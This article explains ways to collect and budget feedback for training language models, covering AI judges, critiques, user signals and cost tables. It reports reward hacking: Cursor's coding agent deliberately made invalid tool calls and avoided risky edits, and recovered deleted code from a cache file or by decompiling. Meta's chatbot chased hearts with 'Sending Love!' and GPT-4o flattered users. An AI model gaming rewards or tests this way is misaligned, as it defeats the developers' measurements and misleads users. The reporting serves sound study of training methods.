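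The method in the last row used no labels and assumed that the larger model's answer was better, which suggests that labels weren't the main source of the gain in DPO. A pair with a large gap contains a good answer to imitate and a bad one to avoid, so it works partly as a demonstration. A developer who can generate such pairs should save human labels for training and checking the reward model, where assuming that the larger model's answer was better did much worse than random selection.

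Active learning can also be used when the reward is verifiable. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) builds it into reinforcement learning so that the developer collects labels only for selected problems.

### Sending the rest to a model

Another way to save human time is to let an AI judge label the comparisons it handles well. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, describes how the research institute Ai2 decided which ones to leave to people:

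1. Ai2 collected both human and GPT-4 labels for more than 10,000 comparisons.
2. It trained reward models on different mixtures of the two and recorded their scores on RewardBench, a standard test.
3. It fitted a formula that predicts the score from how many comparisons of each type went to people. The types include features such as prompt length and how similar the answers are.
4. It used the formula to predict the scores of new mixtures and picked the best.

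A mixture with about 37% human labels beat the all-human dataset. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity. Miranda suggests that simple cases don't need a person, while very complex ones may be as hard for people as for the model. Ai2 needed human labels for a whole dataset to fit the formula, so the method can reduce human labeling only on later datasets, if the formula still works for them.

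A reward model can also label some of its own training data. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on 15% of the human labels in four datasets. Each model then scored the unlabelled answers, kept the pairs it was confident about and trained on its own labels for them. Over several rounds, average accuracy rose by 7.88 percentage points, to 0.3 points below that of models trained on all the human labels.

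The improvement is suspiciously large. On summaries, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 58.0% with 15% of the labels and 68.6% with all of them. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, each doubling of the labels added about 1.1 points. At that rate, the gap would be about 3 points instead of 10.6. The starting models may therefore have been undertrained, in which case part of the gain came from extra training rather than the self-made labels. The method also needs a starting model that does better than chance, and its second round helped little and sometimes hurt. If the first labels favour long answers, the model can become increasingly confident in that bias.

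*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) compared human labels, AI labels and active learning on a classification task rather than in reinforcement learning. Small models learned to recognise hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Human labels cost 8.3 cents each, and labels from GPT-5.2 cost 0.1 cents. Three of the four models tested did better when trained on about 25,000 AI labels, which cost $28, than on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. Choosing comments by active learning didn't reliably beat choosing them at random, perhaps because a filter had already removed irrelevant comments.

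Better questions also improved the labels. In a pilot that asked people for one overall verdict, their agreement was less than a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. Hakimi and colleagues then asked whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, separately, whether it portrayed immigrants negatively, and agreement rose to more than 40% of the way on a similar measure. The same change improved GPT-5.2's labels.

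Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels made 11–30% of their errors with over 90% confidence, compared with 2–14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A developer who sends only low-confidence cases to people would miss these high-confidence errors. Over-optimisation in reinforcement learning could make them more harmful.

### Asking for a sentence instead of a verdict

A labeller who has found a mistake can often describe it in a few seconds. For the wrong answer to the train question, "16:45 to 17:10 is 25 minutes, not 35" shows where the error is and corrects it. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) argues that such critiques contain more information than a score and are cheaper to collect than a full demonstration.

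A developer can use a critique by having the model revise its answer, then training it to write the better version without the critique. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) trains on both the first answers and the revisions, and it did better than score-only methods on eight reasoning tasks.

Critiques can also target a single step in a long task. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a coding agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in one attempt. If one call names a tool that doesn't exist, the final score hardly changes. Cursor inserts a short reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and applies self-distillation to that turn only. A person could write such hints, but software can produce many of them.

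A wrong critique can do more damage than a wrong score. If a labeller wrongly writes that the journey takes 155 minutes, the model learns that false answer, whereas mistakenly failing a correct answer once would only make it slightly less likely. Critics also comment only on what they notice, so they may correct a clumsy sentence but miss a fluent false statement. A sensible safeguard is to keep a critique only if the revised answer passes a test or wins a comparison with the original.

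### Learning from ordinary users

Users of a deployed model give feedback without pay, but most of them give very little. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied heart reactions in Meta's chatbot, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. At that rate, the presence or absence of a heart carries about 0.011 bits of information per message. Meta's training set had a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, and collecting those 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages.

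Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether users would react to a response with a heart, and added it to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave the new reward the most weight received 28% more hearts, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When they optimized too aggressively for hearts, the model ended conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals.

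OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Users in a small trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers thought it behaved slightly oddly. OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

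Users' behavior can be more informative than the ratings they click. In Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor's coding agent learned from signs such as whether users kept its edits, and Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. The share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

The agent found ways around this reward too. Cursor at first discarded attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so the agent learned to make one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Someone looking only at the average reward could easily have missed both tricks.

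Paid labellers can make user signals more reliable. A user may give a thumbs-down because the answer was false or only because it was unwelcome, and a labeller who reads the conversation can tell which. The developer then uses the free user signals to find problems and the labellers' judgments to decide what to reward.

### What $50,000 buys

Consider two developers who each have $50,000 for feedback. One is training a writing assistant and the other a coding agent. The calculation makes these assumptions:

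- Writers earn $40 an hour and software engineers earn $120, and the supplier charges 1.5 times the wage. The developer therefore pays $60 and $180 an hour.
- The writing assistant's answers are 500 tokens long and contain ten sentences. The coding agent's attempts have 50 steps.
- An AI judge costs $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written, Cursor's prices for Composer 2.5. It reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 to compare two pieces of writing, and reads 100,000 and writes 2,000 to compare two coding attempts.
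- The budget covers feedback only, and not the computing for training.

The times in the table are also assumptions, and the coding times are the least certain. Each number is how much feedback the developer would get by using the whole budget on that one kind.

| Kind of feedback | Writing: time each | Writing: number | Coding: time each | Coding: number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two answers | 4 min | 12,500 | 30 min | 555 |
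| Ranking of four answers | 10 min | 5,000 | 60 min | 277 |
| Demonstration | 30 min | 1,666 | 3 hours | 92 |
| Answer with every step marked | 6 min | 8,333 | 60 min | 277 |
| Written critique | 4 min | 12,500 | 20 min | 833 |
| Rubric | 30 min | 1,666 | 60 min | 277 |
| AI comparison | – | 22 million | – | 909,000 |

The marked answers contain about 83,000 sentence labels for writing and 14,000 step labels for coding.

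The writing developer can afford enough comparisons to train a reward model, since Gao and colleagues found that such models did little better than chance below about 2,000. But AI comparisons are so cheap that most of the money should go on checking them and on the cases they handle badly. A reasonable split would be:

- $18,000 to check the AI judge three times during training, with three people judging each of 500 comparisons every time
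- $25,000 for 2,500 human rankings of four answers, on prompts where the judge changes its verdict when the order changes or where the request has several conditions
- $4,500 for two million AI comparisons
- $2,500 to replace early labels that people made before the instructions were clear.

The coding developer can't afford enough human comparisons for a reward model, but tests can do much of the scoring. Cursor makes tasks by having an agent delete a feature from a working program and then asking the model in training to restore it, with the program's own tests as the verifier. This needs little human writing, but it creates loopholes. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct what it needed. People are therefore more useful for inspecting successes than for comparing attempts:

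- $20,000 for 40 hand-built tasks at an assumed $500 each, covering work that existing tests miss
- $15,000 to inspect 250 passing attempts for tricks, at 20 minutes each
- $9,000 for 50 rubrics on matters such as whether the code is easy to maintain
- $6,000 for 100 critiques of common mistakes.

If inspectors check 250 randomly chosen passing attempts and find no tricks, the share of all passing attempts that use tricks is very likely below about 1.2%, provided the inspectors can recognise tricks.

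Some of these choices would change if a price were wrong by a factor of ten.

| Assumed price | If the true price is a tenth | If the true price is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Writing comparison, $4 | The budget buys 125,000, but Aouad and colleagues' formula predicts only about 12% more gain | It buys 1,250, too few for a reward model, and the three planned checks become unaffordable |
| Writing demonstration, $30 | At $3 it costs less than a comparison, so demonstrations should come first if the model still writes poorly | No change, because the plan buys none |
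| Coding comparison, $90 | The budget buys 5,555, enough to try a reward model for code quality | No change, because the plan buys none |
| Hand-built coding task, $500 | $20,000 buys 400 tasks, so hand-built tasks could supply much of the training | It buys four, so the developer has to rely on generated tasks |
| AI comparison, 0.2 cents for writing | No change | $4,500 still buys 200,000, more than ten times the number of pairs in the human rankings |

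The writing plan therefore depends most on the price of a human comparison, and the coding plan depends most on the price of a good task. A developer can measure both prices in a small pilot before committing the rest of the money.

### Choosing the kind of feedback

How best to spend the budget depends mostly on the answers to five questions. These answers can change during training, so a developer may start with demonstrations and move to scores once the model begins to succeed.

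| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can a program check the result? | Pay people to build tasks, write tests and look for loopholes | Use rankings, rubrics or an AI judge, and have people check the judge on fresh answers |
| Does the model already succeed some of the time? | Use scores, and choose tasks it neither always passes nor always fails | Start with demonstrations, easier tasks or partial credit |
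| Can people judge answers they couldn't write? | Buy comparisons or rankings, which can take the model beyond its labellers | Split the work into parts that people can judge, or hire experts who can |
| Is there a better model to act as teacher? | Have it grade the student's own answers, and pay people to look for its mistakes | Use critiques, or human labels on the model's latest answers |
| Would an undetected error be costly? | Pay several experts per item and inspect answers that passed, including those with high confidence | Collect one label per item and spend the savings on more varied prompts |
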